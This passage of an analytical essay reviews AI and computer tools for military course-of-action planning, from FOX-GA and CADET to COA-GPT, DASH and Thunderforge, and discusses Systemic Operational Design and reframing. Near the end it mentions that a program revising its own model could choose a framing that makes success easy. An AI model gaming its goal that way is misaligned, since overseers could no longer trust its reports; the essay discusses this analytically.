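2. Fight each plan in six quick simulated battles, one against each of six scripted enemy plans, and average the scores.
3. Pair the plans and swap parts of their strings, with an occasional random change.
4. Keep the best of the results and repeat.

FOX-GA evaluated 3,000 plans a minute, while a staff needed 10 to 15 minutes to work through one friendly plan against one enemy plan. Without safeguards, a genetic algorithm tends to produce near copies of a single good plan. Officers want real alternatives, so Hayes and Schlabach made the program preserve plans that arranged the units differently.

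The brigade's mission was "handed down from above." A commander could choose between two scores, one based on the relative strength of the two forces after the battle and another that also counted ground won or lost. Averaging a plan's scores over the six enemy plans treats those six as equally likely, which can favor a plan that does badly against one of them. For example, a plan that scores 90 against five enemy plans and 0 against the sixth averages 75, so it would rank above one that scores 70 against all six, although an enemy that anticipated it would choose the sixth.

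Hayes and Schlabach compared the genetic algorithm with two simpler search methods, using the same simulator and score for all three. The genetic algorithm far outperformed random search. A method that made small improvements to random plans also did well, and it covered 45 types of plan compared with the genetic algorithm's 23, but the genetic algorithm found better plans within each type. This was a good test of the search, but it couldn't show whether the plans were any good, since every method relied on FOX-GA's own simulator. In 1998 the program handled only one scenario, and a detailed evaluation with military users was still to come.

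Other systems kept the genetic algorithm but changed the score. A 2002 system, described in *Computational military tactical planning system*, has the commander enter preferences among possible outcomes of the battle and converts them into the score that its genetic algorithm tries to maximize. Entering these preferences is closer to answering a decision analyst's trade-off questions than choosing between two fixed scores is. A Norwegian program assigns units to tasks, times and places once the staff has identified the tasks. Norwegian officers had asked for it, and according to *Using a genetic algorithm to solve the troops-to-tasks problem*, NATO's planning tool had no module for optimizing this step.

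### The critics of the High Performance Knowledge Bases program

In DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases program, which ran in the late 1990s, teams of researchers built programs called critics that evaluated COAs but didn't generate them. An officer supplied a finished COA as a sketch on a map and a written statement that opened with the mission. The critics looked for its strengths and weaknesses, using large stores of formal knowledge about terrain, units and doctrine. One critic, from Gheorghe Tecuci's group, assessed how well a COA followed principles of war such as surprise. The group's later center of gravity program, Disciple-COG, grew out of the same line of work.

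Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, took part in the program with a war game called Capture the Flag. His talk summary, *Deep Understanding of Courses of Action*, gives two assessments of what the program had achieved. The headline claims that computers can understand courses of action well enough to assist a command staff, but the notes below it say that programs must understand military operations "much better than they do now" before they can be useful to commanders. The second assessment fits the division of labor better, because critiquing software whose only information about the mission is a line in the officer's statement can't determine whether it was the right mission.

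### CADET against human staffs

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which the Army and DARPA funded from the late 1990s, filled in the details of a plan that a commander had outlined. Kott and colleagues describe the input as an electronic version of the commander's sketch and statement, with two to 20 high-level tasks. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET turned these into a schedule of up to 500 actions, with routes, fuel, ammunition and expected losses.

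CADET expanded the plan in small steps of 10 to 20 activities. After each step it scheduled the new activities, found routes for them and estimated losses, so that later steps could use the results. It handled the enemy with a rule of thumb from Army staff procedure. If one friendly unit had to pass through another's lines, CADET assumed that enemy artillery in range would fire on it, then added tasks to locate the guns and shoot back. It stopped at this third move because further moves added only detail that users did not value.

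When the schedule didn't work, for example because a unit couldn't arrive in time, CADET finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. A classical planner would have reported that no plan existed. Kott and colleagues found that officers often knew a way around the problem or were willing to accept the risk once they could see the whole plan.

The main test of CADET used five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the schedules that staffs had written by hand at the time. CADET produced its own schedules from the same sketches, and a retired officer changed or deleted 2 or 3 percent of the entries. Nine judges, most of them serving Army and Marine officers, graded four schedules each without knowing how each was made. A grade of 5 meant typical current practice. To detect bias against computers, the researchers also prepared a disguised copy of each schedule. They tidied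 the human ones to look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's.

CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4. Kott and colleagues give the averages for the undisguised schedules separately, and their other figures imply roughly what the disguised ones received:

| | Original appearance | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Human staffs | 3.9 | About 5.0 |
| CADET, lightly edited | 4.4 | About 4.0 |

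Human plans that somebody had cleaned up apparently got the best grades. Tidiness seems to have affected the grades more than who did the planning, though there were so few grades that the pattern could be chance.

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET worked without loss of quality, but their data can't rule out a noticeable loss, only a very large one. The judges gave only 36 grades, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If half of these were for CADET and all were independent, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 points in favor of the human staffs to 1.1 points in favor of CADET.

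The speed advantage is much larger. Each CADET plan took 0.4 person-hours, against about 16 for a staff. Nobody had timed the staffs, so the 16 hours is an estimate from people who had seen similar exercises. The 0.4 hours excludes the time to enter the commander's sketch and statement, on the grounds that a modern headquarters would already have them digitally. If entering them took two hours (an invented figure), CADET would be about seven times as fast as a staff instead of 40.

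In a second experiment, at Fort Leavenworth, one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used CADET with other aids. The aided team finished much faster, and its plans were of comparable quality. DARPA used CADET in a program on future command posts, and two Army laboratories built it into their own tools.

Kott and colleagues rejected game theory for CADET partly because it would have generated its own strategy, while the program had to follow the commander's. They write that a CADET plan is "highly dependent on the quality" of the outline it starts from. By design, CADET did not set the commander's aims or main idea.

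### RAID and Deep Green

Alexander Kott next worked on DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making program (RAID), which tried to predict what insurgents in a city would do over the next half hour and to recommend countermoves. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the program's first two experiments, both from 2005. One part of the software treated the conflict as a game and searched both sides' possible moves and countermoves. Another inferred the mood and goals of each enemy team from its behavior, and a third looked for deception.

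In each war game, the friendly commander had to attack a place, defend it or withdraw. The same commander played one game with RAID's advice and a matching game with a staff of four experts instead. Five experienced players ran the insurgents and couldn't tell whether the commander was using RAID or the staff. A weighted score combined progress toward the mission, enemy killed, friendly losses and civilian harm. The researchers adjusted the weights for each type of mission, and experts reviewed them.

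Commanders scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs of games. If the two were equally good, RAID would win at least 11 pairs by chance about 24 percent of the time. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. The statistical significance of that difference was 81 percent, well below the usual 95 percent.

There is stronger evidence that RAID predicted enemy movements better than the staff did. The staff's predictions of enemy teams' locations were off by about twice as much as RAID's. RAID also identified demoralized enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. The two did about equally well at recognizing feints, with RAID recognizing four of the insurgents' nine and the staff three.

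In these experiments both sides knew the position and strength of every unit on the map, as in chess. Ownby and Kott planned for each side to start the next phase with about a quarter of that information. According to a draft Wikipedia article, *Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, the program ended in 2008, but its game-search software remained in use. The draft also reports that by 2021 the US armed forces and two defense agencies had funded 18 projects that used the software, though it is a poor source for such a count.

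DARPA's Deep Green, whose name alludes to the chess computer Deep Blue, began as RAID was ending and was more ambitious. A commander would sketch options on a map, a simulator would project many possible outcomes, and another component would compare those outcomes with reports from the battle. If the battle was heading toward an outcome nobody had planned for, the system would prompt the commander for new options. People would therefore still provide the purpose and the main ideas, while the computer predicted what might follow. DARPA never turned the whole design into a tool that the Army adopted, and no public test of the complete system is comparable to those of CADET or RAID.

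### COA-GPT

Language models removed much of the labor of building these programs. CADET needed hand-written rules for every kind of activity, whereas the Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) started with a general model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and a prompt. The prompt contained a few sentences of doctrine, a description of the terrain, a list of units and a mission. The model returned a named plan with one order for every friendly unit. A person could then ask for changes in plain English.

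They tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. In the scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy all 17 enemy units and finally seize an objective on the far side. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat over a bridge.

This score doesn't quite match the mission. As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, the score doesn't reward seizing the objective, so a force that crossed the river, destroyed the enemy without loss and then stopped without taking it would get full marks. It also gives a friendly unit lost the same weight as an enemy unit destroyed, so a plan that destroys 17 units and loses seven ties with one that destroys 12 and loses two. Many commanders would prefer the second. Equal weighting might suit a game, but the mission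 doesn't specify it, so someone had to choose it.

Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan was run ten times. With only text input and no human feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the earlier AI methods, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. It also lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the others could react throughout the battle. If so, COA-GPT was at a disadvantage in the comparison with the expert.

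The feedback made the task easier by supplying much of the plan. Every plan received the same two instructions, which the researchers had written in advance. One told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The other told it to send only the scout to a named bridge, split most of the remaining units into two groups and attack the enemy's artillery. Goecks and Waytowich claim that COA-GPT produces plans aligned with the commander's intent, but the experiment shows only that the model followed two explicit orders. The prompt also asked the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, so the model had to justify its own plans on the tests that a staff would apply. The enemy held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and the researchers list a more realistic opponent as future work.

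Two years later the Army took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise held from 17 to 29 July 2026. An Army release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the software as experimental and gives no figures for how well it planned. The software's designers can now swap models without rebuilding the system, so the results with GPT-4 Turbo are a poor guide to the current version.

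Amar Marathe, who manages the project, said that clearly communicating intent to machines across a distributed team of soldiers and systems was a major scientific hurdle. At Fort Irwin, the Army addressed it with a graphic interface that lets leaders at several levels draw on a shared map, as the designers of Deep Green had wanted. Drawing is a good way to show where a unit should go and which bridge it should use, but it is less helpful for explaining why, or how many losses the bridge is worth.

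### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, held in Las Vegas that summer, teams had to match an already identified target with an aircraft and a weapon. Six companies and one Air Force team wrote software for the task, and crews who used it competed against crews who didn't.

Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software generated ten COAs in roughly eight seconds, while the human operators took 16 minutes to generate three. But the software's COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable." For example, the software might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for clouds that would blind the sensor.

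Officials gave other figures to MeriTalk, a government technology site:

| | Claude's account | Officials' preliminary results |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the software to respond | About 8 seconds | Under 10 seconds |
| Number of options | 10, against 3 for the operators | 30 times as many as human-only teams |
| Quality | Some not viable | "Comparable" to human performance; 70 percent valid |

Ten options is about three times as many as three, not 30 times. The officials also reported that two of the companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. The accounts may describe different teams or different ways of counting, but a reader can't reconcile them. The developers thought a single adjustment would have raised the valid share from 70 percent to more than 90. Even then, several hundred of the 6,000 solutions could have been invalid.

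An officer doesn't have to check them all. If 70 percent are valid, someone who goes down the list until one passes needs to look at only 1.4 options on average, so most of the time saved survives. That depends on the officer recognizing a bad option. Suppose that the officer misses one bad option in ten. The chance that the accepted option is bad is then

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.04

If the officer misses half of them, it rises to about 0.18. Clouds and infrared sensors are an easy case, because a programmer can add clear skies as a precondition. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Claude blamed some of the errors on the developers' two-week schedule and concluded that a human would have to check the COAs "for the foreseeable future."

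The official accounts were more enthusiastic. According to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, an Air Force unit that studies human performance collected the data, which confirmed that AI can speed up decisions with people at the center. At a similar trial, a battle manager told DefenseScoop that a run without AI took about ten minutes and that the tools made it much faster. Developers there often sat beside the operators and improved the software between runs, so the last runs tested software they had tuned to the simulation.

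A third DASH experiment followed. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the year's series as joint work with Canada and Britain. In January 2026 the Air Force announced that AI tools had beaten human planners in one of its experiments. Breaking Defense (2026) gives reasons for caution about this result. Most of the participants knew air operations, and one, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with the electronic warfare capabilities in the problem. They also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. However, the article adds that the software also lacked a staff college education and years of experience in joint operations.

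### Thunderforge at two commands

Thunderforge is meant for a much higher level of command. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced it in March 2025 with the company Scale AI in the lead. The unit describes a system in which "AI agents simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action" (Washington Times, 2025). These agents are language models that can use other software and work through a task in several steps. The unit's release, as copied by AI for Less Suffering, says the system is for operational and theater-level planning and is to begin at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. A theater command's plans are much closer to political aims than a brigade's, so Thunderforge could become the most informative case.

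So far the public evidence comes mostly from the vendor. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, Scale AI promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%." *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a Breaking Defense item about the same e-book, reports the narrower claim that a "leading defense research organization" found planning teams completed *mission analysis* 36 percent faster, with output as good as that of control groups or better. Neither page names the organization, and searches found no published report of the test.

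The difference between the two versions matters because mission analysis, in which a staff studies its orders and works out what it has to do, is only one stage of planning. If it takes a quarter of all planning time, a 36 percent saving there cuts the total by 9 percent. The figure is also ambiguous because it could refer to speed, and a team that works at 1.36 times the normal speed saves only 26 percent of its time. Without a report, outsiders cannot check how many teams took part, who judged the quality, or what orders the teams analyzed.

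Scale AI's system for testing COAs is also partly unbuilt. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, write on the company's blog that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to validate COAs. Thousands of runs would measure very precisely how a plan performs in the simulator, but any flaw in the simulator would affect every run. Gokmen (2026), in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*, reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon awarded the company a $500 million contract for data analysis and decision support, five times the size of the previous one. The contract is evidence of demand but doesn't show how good the plans are.

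### US Space Command's planning summit

*US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a meeting of more than 70 leaders in Colorado Springs on 18–21 November 2025. Each directorate and component received five campaign objectives and the command's guidance. Four teams then used three AI tools to look for ways to contribute to US Space Command's 2026 campaign order.

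Each team worked from a different viewpoint, such as Space Command supporting other commands or being supported by them. The teams switched tools after the first day to compare them. Staff collected the doctrine and manuals for the tools to draw on, then verified the results, a method one organizer called "AI generated, human curated."

The team that imagined other forces supporting Space Command produced the most options. Oxford's account doesn't report how many of the options were usable, how long they took or what the same people would have produced without AI. The inputs were broader than a bridge to seize or a target to strike, but the five objectives were set before the teams began.

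### Programs that help to write the mission

The closest thing to a counterexample is an experiment on mission analysis reported in Small Wars Journal. Fourteen students worked as a conventional staff from a higher headquarters' order and its annexes, and produced the usual documents, including a problem statement and a statement of their own mission. Two other students built AI agents on Palantir software to do the same analysis. The article presents the findings as a blueprint for faster mission analysis.

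Here the agents produced the mission themselves, but they derived it from a military order, in which a higher staff had already turned political aims into tasks for its subordinates. Going from "restore Kuwait's legitimate government" to the missions of a theater command takes more interpretation than going from a corps order to a division's mission. Faster analysis also doesn't mean that the mission statement was right. Thunderforge's 36 percent, if it holds up, has the same limits unless the teams in that test started from political guidance.

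*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a system in which a language model reads the higher headquarters' plan and carries out the mission analysis. The paper also cites studies in which language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. Those models handled political aims directly, but they were choosing moves in a game, where nobody has to check that a military mission matches what a real president meant.

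Secrecy may explain some of the gap in the evidence. Park and colleagues write that security rules and commercial interests limit what anyone publishes about complete systems, and the Pacific and European commands may know things about Thunderforge that outsiders don't. Public tests are also scarce because few benchmarks systematically assess how models behave in military decisions, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025).

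The history also reflects what researchers chose to attempt. They started with battles because a test needs a result that somebody can score, and in a battle one can count bridges crossed and units lost. CADET's designers also wanted to leave strategy to the commander. So the pattern is weak evidence about what a current language model could do with a political directive. A model would certainly write a mission statement if asked, but there is no public test of whether the statement is any good.

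CADET's blind grading would suit such a test. One person would write an invented political directive and, as in the Risk experiment, privately record what each clause was meant to achieve. Several human staffs and several models would then write the military mission that follows from the directive. An editor would put all the answers into the same format, since tidiness may have swayed CADET's judges. The directive's writer would then grade the answers without knowing who wrote which.

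## The case for framing the problem before specifying it

FOX-GA, CADET and COA-GPT all planned for missions and forces that people had described to them beforehand. One school of military thought objects to starting from such a description. Its members argue that the hard part of a confusing conflict is working out what the problem is, and that a staff has to keep doing this because it learns more as it acts. A staff that begins with a fixed end state may efficiently solve the wrong problem. If the school is right, even a perfect translation of a government's guidance could mislead a planner, because the guidance might rest on a misunderstanding of the conflict.

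### Systemic Operational Design

The school's best-known method came from Israel. In the early 1990s the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) still prepared mainly for tank battles against neighboring states, although it increasingly faced Palestinian and Lebanese militias. In 1994 it set up the Operational Theory Research Institute to study how tactics connect with strategy. Shimon Naveh, a brigadier general who led the institute with Dov Tamari, thought the IDF had fought the Yom Kippur War with tactical skill but little understanding of what its battles achieved together. *Systemic Operational Design* (Przybyło, 2023), a critical history, describes an institute that had almost total autonomy and whose members read very widely.

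The institute called its method Systemic Operational Design (SOD). In *A Case Against Systemic Operational Design*, Vego (2009) lists Soviet military theory, French postmodern philosophy, psychology, architecture and urban planning among SOD's sources, but considers general system theory the most important. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, its founder, distinguished closed systems from open ones, which keep changing through exchange with their surroundings. If an enemy is an open system, it adapts to its surroundings as well as to attacks, so any description of it goes out of date.

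Architecture influenced both the reading list and the division of labor. Much of the reading dated from around 1968, and Vego counts Clifford Geertz and Gregory Bateson among the architects on the list, though both were anthropologists. Under this division, a "strategic sponsor" gives an often ambiguous directive, an "operational architect" turns it into military objectives, and "tactical artisans" pursue these with largely fixed tools. Vague guidance is a nuisance for an encoder, but Naveh's architect expects it and treats interpreting it as the main job.

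The architect's team works through seven discussions, which Naveh called discourses. The questions in the last column are illustrations:

| Discourse | What the team works out | A question for the Gulf in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| System framing | Which actors and connections matter, and what the directive means | Do Iraq's Shia and Kurds belong in the picture, or only the two armies? |
| Rival as rationale | The opponent's goals, values and view of the world | Why does Saddam think he can keep Kuwait? |
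| Command as rationale | Whether the existing command structure suits the problem | Who will negotiate the cease-fire? |
| Logistics as rationale | Whether the existing resources suit it | How long can the force stay in Saudi Arabia? |
| Operation framing | What kind of operation follows, and what force can achieve | Does the operation end at the border? |
| Operational effects | Which tensions in the rival's system to exploit | Whose loyalty would a defeat weaken? |
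| Forms of function | Tasks that planners can schedule | Which units do what, and when? |

The discussions move from the abstract to the concrete, but the team can return to an earlier one whenever it learns something. The first discussion produces a document that shows how the designers understand the sponsor's directive. The document resembles a back-brief but also covers who and what the conflict involves.

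SOD also reverses the usual direction of planning. According to Vego, its advocates plan forward from present conditions to the next feasible step, treat the end state as a distant aiming point, and reject measures of effectiveness. They credit Chinese military thinkers with the idea that nobody can know the ideal outcome, but people can usually tell better from worse. A program based on this idea would compare states instead of testing for a goal condition. However, a program that accepts only steps that improve matters will get stuck, and would never have found Tran Hung Dao's plan against the Mongols, which began with a retreat.

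### The 2006 Lebanon war

Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, captured two Israeli soldiers on 12 July 2006, and Israel's government decided that night to take immediate military action. For most of the next 34 days, Israel relied on air strikes, artillery and limited ground attacks while rockets kept landing on its towns. It launched a large ground offensive only when a UN cease-fire resolution was close, and the offensive achieved little.

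Three months earlier, General Dan Halutz, the chief of staff, had signed the IDF's first written doctrine for strategy and operations. It mixed SOD with effects-based operations and relied heavily on precise fire from a distance. Przybyło quotes an interview that Ron Tira, the Israeli critic of end states, gave to Matt Matthews, who studied the war for the US Army. Tira said many experienced officers understood no more than half of the document's 170 pages. Units received orders to "render the enemy incoherent" or make the enemy feel "chased down." Tira thought orders should specify what to occupy and what to blow up, because commanders who received the new phrases didn't know what to do and couldn't judge their progress. A machine planner would have had the same trouble, since neither phrase includes a test for success.

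The Winograd Commission (2008), which the Israeli government appointed to investigate the war, emphasized a different failure. By the commission's account, Israel had two coherent options after the first night: a short, hard blow, mainly from a distance, or a large ground operation to clear southern Lebanon of Hezbollah's military infrastructure. Israel went to war without an exit strategy and before choosing between them, and its leaders still hadn't chosen weeks later. The commission's official English summary doesn't mention SOD. The Nation's *Israel's Winograd Commission blasts Olmert, Peretz, Halutz* reports that an interim report had already assigned primary responsibility to the prime minister, the defense minister and Halutz.

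There were other causes too. Budget cuts and years of patrolling the West Bank and Gaza had left tank crews and reserve units badly undertrained. Israeli reviews that RAND summarized condemned the reliance on air power alone and found the campaign plans for southern Lebanon outdated. Hezbollah had also organized its fighters in largely independent cells, so there were few points where a strike could collapse the whole system.

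Defenders of SOD answer that the IDF had dropped it before the war. According to Vego, the retired American general Huba Wass de Czege claimed that the new leadership rejected SOD early in 2006, shelved the plans based on it and retired its advocates. Naveh blamed Halutz for failing to understand the new doctrine. But Naveh also said that SOD was the core of that doctrine, which makes it harder to argue that the IDF had abandoned SOD.

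SOD can hardly have determined how the whole army fought. The institute taught it to only 105 officers between 1996 and 2002, and half of them had left the service by 2006. Israel's state comptroller found that the institute had published nothing on systemic doctrine in 12 years. The institute's head said this was because the knowledge kept changing. The case against SOD's vocabulary is stronger, because the new terms reached officers who had never taken the course.

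The commission's main finding favors neither school. Planners who start from an end state would have wanted the government to choose one, and designers would have wanted it to ask what kind of opponent Hezbollah was. In an interview with Matthews, quoted in CNAS's *Look, Hezbollah are Lebanese patriots* (2008), Naveh described Hezbollah's members as patriots who pursue their own political and military agenda. A model based on that view would have to include Lebanese politics as well as rocket launchers.

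### Design in US Army doctrine

The US Army encountered SOD before the Lebanon war. Its School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains planners, became involved in 2005 through an exercise called Unified Quest. In July 2007 the school received the mission to develop design for the Army, according to its *Art of Design* (2019).

Przybyło describes an early trial in which students at the school worked with Naveh to apply SOD to two Second World War campaigns, the Allied landings in North Africa and the recapture of the Philippines. They found that it gave a small team a better understanding of the problem. But it required more than a basic knowledge of systems theory and philosophy, and the planners who received the finished design had trouble implementing it. The designers had learned by talking to one another, and much of what they learned didn't reach officers who hadn't taken part in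 the discussions. Something similar happened to the Risk players' goals, though here the readers were trained staff officers.

The Army put a simpler version of SOD into Field Manual 5-0 in 2010. *Unleashing Design* (Cardon and Leonard, 2010), by two Army officers, reports that SOD had proved too complicated for most commanders and depended too much on their staffs. The new version has three activities: framing the environment, framing the problem and considering operational approaches. If events don't make sense, the commander reframes, revising the staff's understanding of the environment and the problem. The Army has called this approach the Army Design Methodology since 2012.

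The manual describes design as "neither a process nor a checklist." Some of SOD's admirers think the Army and its imitators produced something close to a checklist anyway. Graicer (2017), in *Self Disruption*, shows that Naveh's own method moved on from framing to later concepts she calls drift and tensions. The abstract compares other militaries' versions to cheap copies and to the game of Telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it along. The confusion comes partly from the word "design" itself, and Small Wars Journal distinguishes the Army's design from both SOD and the older idea of designing operations.

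Cardon and Leonard's account gives the critics some support. In the first activity, the staff reviews its guidance and determines the desired end state, which should be clearly defined and attainable. Cardon and Leonard also want clear measures of effectiveness. Naveh had rejected such measures and kept the end state distant. However, the end state is part of the environmental frame, so a commander who reframes can presumably change it too. The students' trial suggests that a version without recognizable steps would not have been used outside the classroom.

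Joint doctrine took up the same ideas. General Mattis, who had banned effects-based operations from his command the year before, wrote in October 2009 that staffs tended to use standard planning processes mechanically. The Joint Staff's *Planner's Handbook for Operational Design* (2011) concedes that joint doctrine had concentrated on the details of elements such as center of gravity analysis and neglected the thinking that should come first.

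### Vego's objections and a reply

Vego would keep the traditional method. He argues that logic and common sense require planners to start with the strategic end state that political leaders set, then work backward to a manageable number of intermediate objectives. In his view, separating designers from planners breaks up what should be one process, and giving them different vocabularies invites misunderstanding. He calls the theory behind SOD pseudoscientific, accuses Naveh of misreading the Soviet theorists, and finds no evidence that SOD has worked outside Israel.

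Whether framing helps a staff doesn't depend on Naveh's reading of the Soviets, which may have been wrong. The practical objections are more serious, and the students' difficulties support them. Vego's argument from Lebanon is weaker because he grants that SOD was only one factor, and we can't tell how much it contributed from a single war whose outcome had so many other causes.

On reframing, Vego replies that the traditional method always told commanders to reevaluate their objectives and the center of gravity after a drastic change. *Beyond the Pale*, by Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer and a leading advocate of design, can serve as an answer. It depicts modern military institutions as single-loop learners, a term the organizational theorist Chris Argyris explained with a thermostat, which corrects a room's temperature but can't determine whether its setting is right. Similarly, a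 staff that picks a new center of gravity still assumes that the enemy has one. A contributor to Small Wars Journal makes a similar point about chess, where a beginner who plans in the military's usual way thinks only about the pieces on the board. Such a player can change every move without considering why the opponent is playing.

### Reframing as a change of model

The objection has a precise form. Let *F* be the facts that a classical planner can record, *A* its actions, *s*₀ its initial state and *G* its goal condition. Each kind of revision changes a different part:

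| Revision | What changes |
|---|---|
| New plan after a setback | The sequence of actions |
| New information | *s*₀ |
| New goal | *G*, still written with the facts in *F* |
| Reframing | *F* and *A*, and usually *s*₀ and *G* with them |

Let φ(*w*) be the state that a program records for a real situation *w*, namely the facts in *F* that are true there. If two situations have the same state, so that

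φ(*w*₁) = φ(*w*₂)

then every goal condition written in *F* is true of both or false of both. Two districts might have equally many insurgents, the same roads and the same weapons caches, but a corrupt judge in only one of them. If *F* contains no judges, the planner can't tell the districts apart, and no new goal in the same vocabulary will help.

Here are two ways to model an insurgency in such a district:

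| | A military force | A dispute over local government |
|---|---|---|
| Things in the model | Fighters, weapons caches, roads | Villages, judges, land claims |
| Actions | Raid, patrol, block a road | Replace a judge, hear a claim, guard a court |
| Goal | Fewer than 400 fighters | Villagers take land disputes to the government's court |
| Sign of progress | Fighters killed or captured | Share of disputes that reach the court |

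In this invented example, raids remove 20 percent of the fighters and 200 recruits join each month. The number of fighters settles where losses equal recruits, at 200/0.2 = 1,000. A staff using the first model treats recruitment as fixed, so it expects twice as many raids to remove 40 percent a month and bring the number down to 200/0.4 = 500.

In fact, the judge takes bribes to give away farmers' land, which drives 100 men a month to join the insurgents. Anger at the raids drives another 100, and this second figure grows in proportion to the raids. With *k* times the original number of raids, the number of fighters settles at

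(100 + 100*k*) / (0.2*k*) = 500 + 500/*k*

Doubling the raids therefore leaves 750 fighters, and no number of raids gets the total below 500. Replacing the judge brings it down to 500 without any extra raids.

The staff can explain the 750 without suspecting the judge by raising its estimate of recruitment from 200 to 300. It then expects four times the original raids to leave 375 fighters. When it finds 625, it raises the estimate to 500. A program could notice that the recruitment estimate keeps rising, though recruitment is supposed to be fixed, and could work out that raids cause recruitment. It would then predict the number of fighters perfectly and advise against more raids, but it still couldn't recommend replacing the judge.

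The best-known success that SOD's advocates claim was a change of this kind. In April 2002, Israeli paratroopers under Colonel Aviv Kochavi attacked Palestinian fighters in Nablus by blasting through the walls between buildings and staying out of the streets. Kochavi described this in the institute's language as reinterpreting space. In a planner's model, the change adds an action, "breach a wall," and new connections between rooms. A planner whose map contained only streets and doors could not have found this plan, however long it searched.

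Including judges, walls and everything else from the start would not reliably avoid reframing, because nobody can list everything that might matter. It would also make the search far larger. Since the late 1980s, researchers have written programs that invent new concepts from data, which weakens the claim that a program's vocabulary must stay fixed. Such a program could discover the judge's role if its data recorded court decisions, but a staff that sees only a military force has little reason to collect such records.

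Reframing can also be an excuse. A commander who is failing to reduce the number of fighters might announce that the real problem is governance and that the courts are improving. The Army's 2008 version of design, which Vego summarizes, guards against this by requiring the staff to get approval for its statement of the problem. A program that proposes a new model should also have to get approval, since choosing a new goal is up to the government.

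### Language models and new framings

Unlike a classical planner, a language model isn't limited to a fixed list of facts. It could suggest a land dispute, a family feud or a smuggling business within seconds if asked what might be driving the insurgency. So the formal objection applies to the search program and its specification, but not to the model that helps write them.

Useful framings are also often old. Przybyło thinks Kochavi could have found his tactics in military history without the philosophy, because George Patton and the armies that fought at Stalingrad had used similar ones. Language models have trained on a great deal of military history, so they might be good at retrieving forgotten precedents.

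Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover only parts of the job. The models that Balyo and colleagues tested usually noticed when a request mentioned a concept missing from the formal model, but an order to reduce the number of fighters wouldn't mention a judge. At US Space Command's planning summit and in the student experiment on mission analysis, the AI tools worked within a frame that people had already set.

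Letting a program change its own model is also risky. Automatic repair can make a delivery problem solvable by adding a road that doesn't exist, and a language model that proposes framings could similarly pick one that makes success easy. A second model might not catch the mistake, as Rosa and colleagues found with the critic in their pipeline, though that critic was a weak model.

Language models also write fluent phrases that nobody can test, which was SOD's failing in Lebanon. A staff can guard against this by requiring every proposed framing to list its objects, actions and goal, along with a prediction that differs from the current model's. For the insurgency, the staff could double the raids in one district and replace the judge in another similar one:

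| Model | Fighters after doubling the raids | Fighters after replacing the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A military force | 500 | 1,000 |
| A dispute over local government | 750 | 500 |

Real districts are never this similar, and fighters are hard to count, so the results would be less clear. But the staff would know what to look for and could encode the better model for the planner.

Researchers could test how well language models frame problems by inventing an insurgency whose hidden cause is a corrupt judge. They would give several models and several human design teams the same order to reduce the number of fighters, along with a few hundred pages of reports that mention the judge's rulings only in passing. They would then count how many models and teams identified the judge as the cause without prompting. A second set of reports, in which the judge is honest and the fighters come from across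 the border, would show how many blame local government regardless of the evidence.
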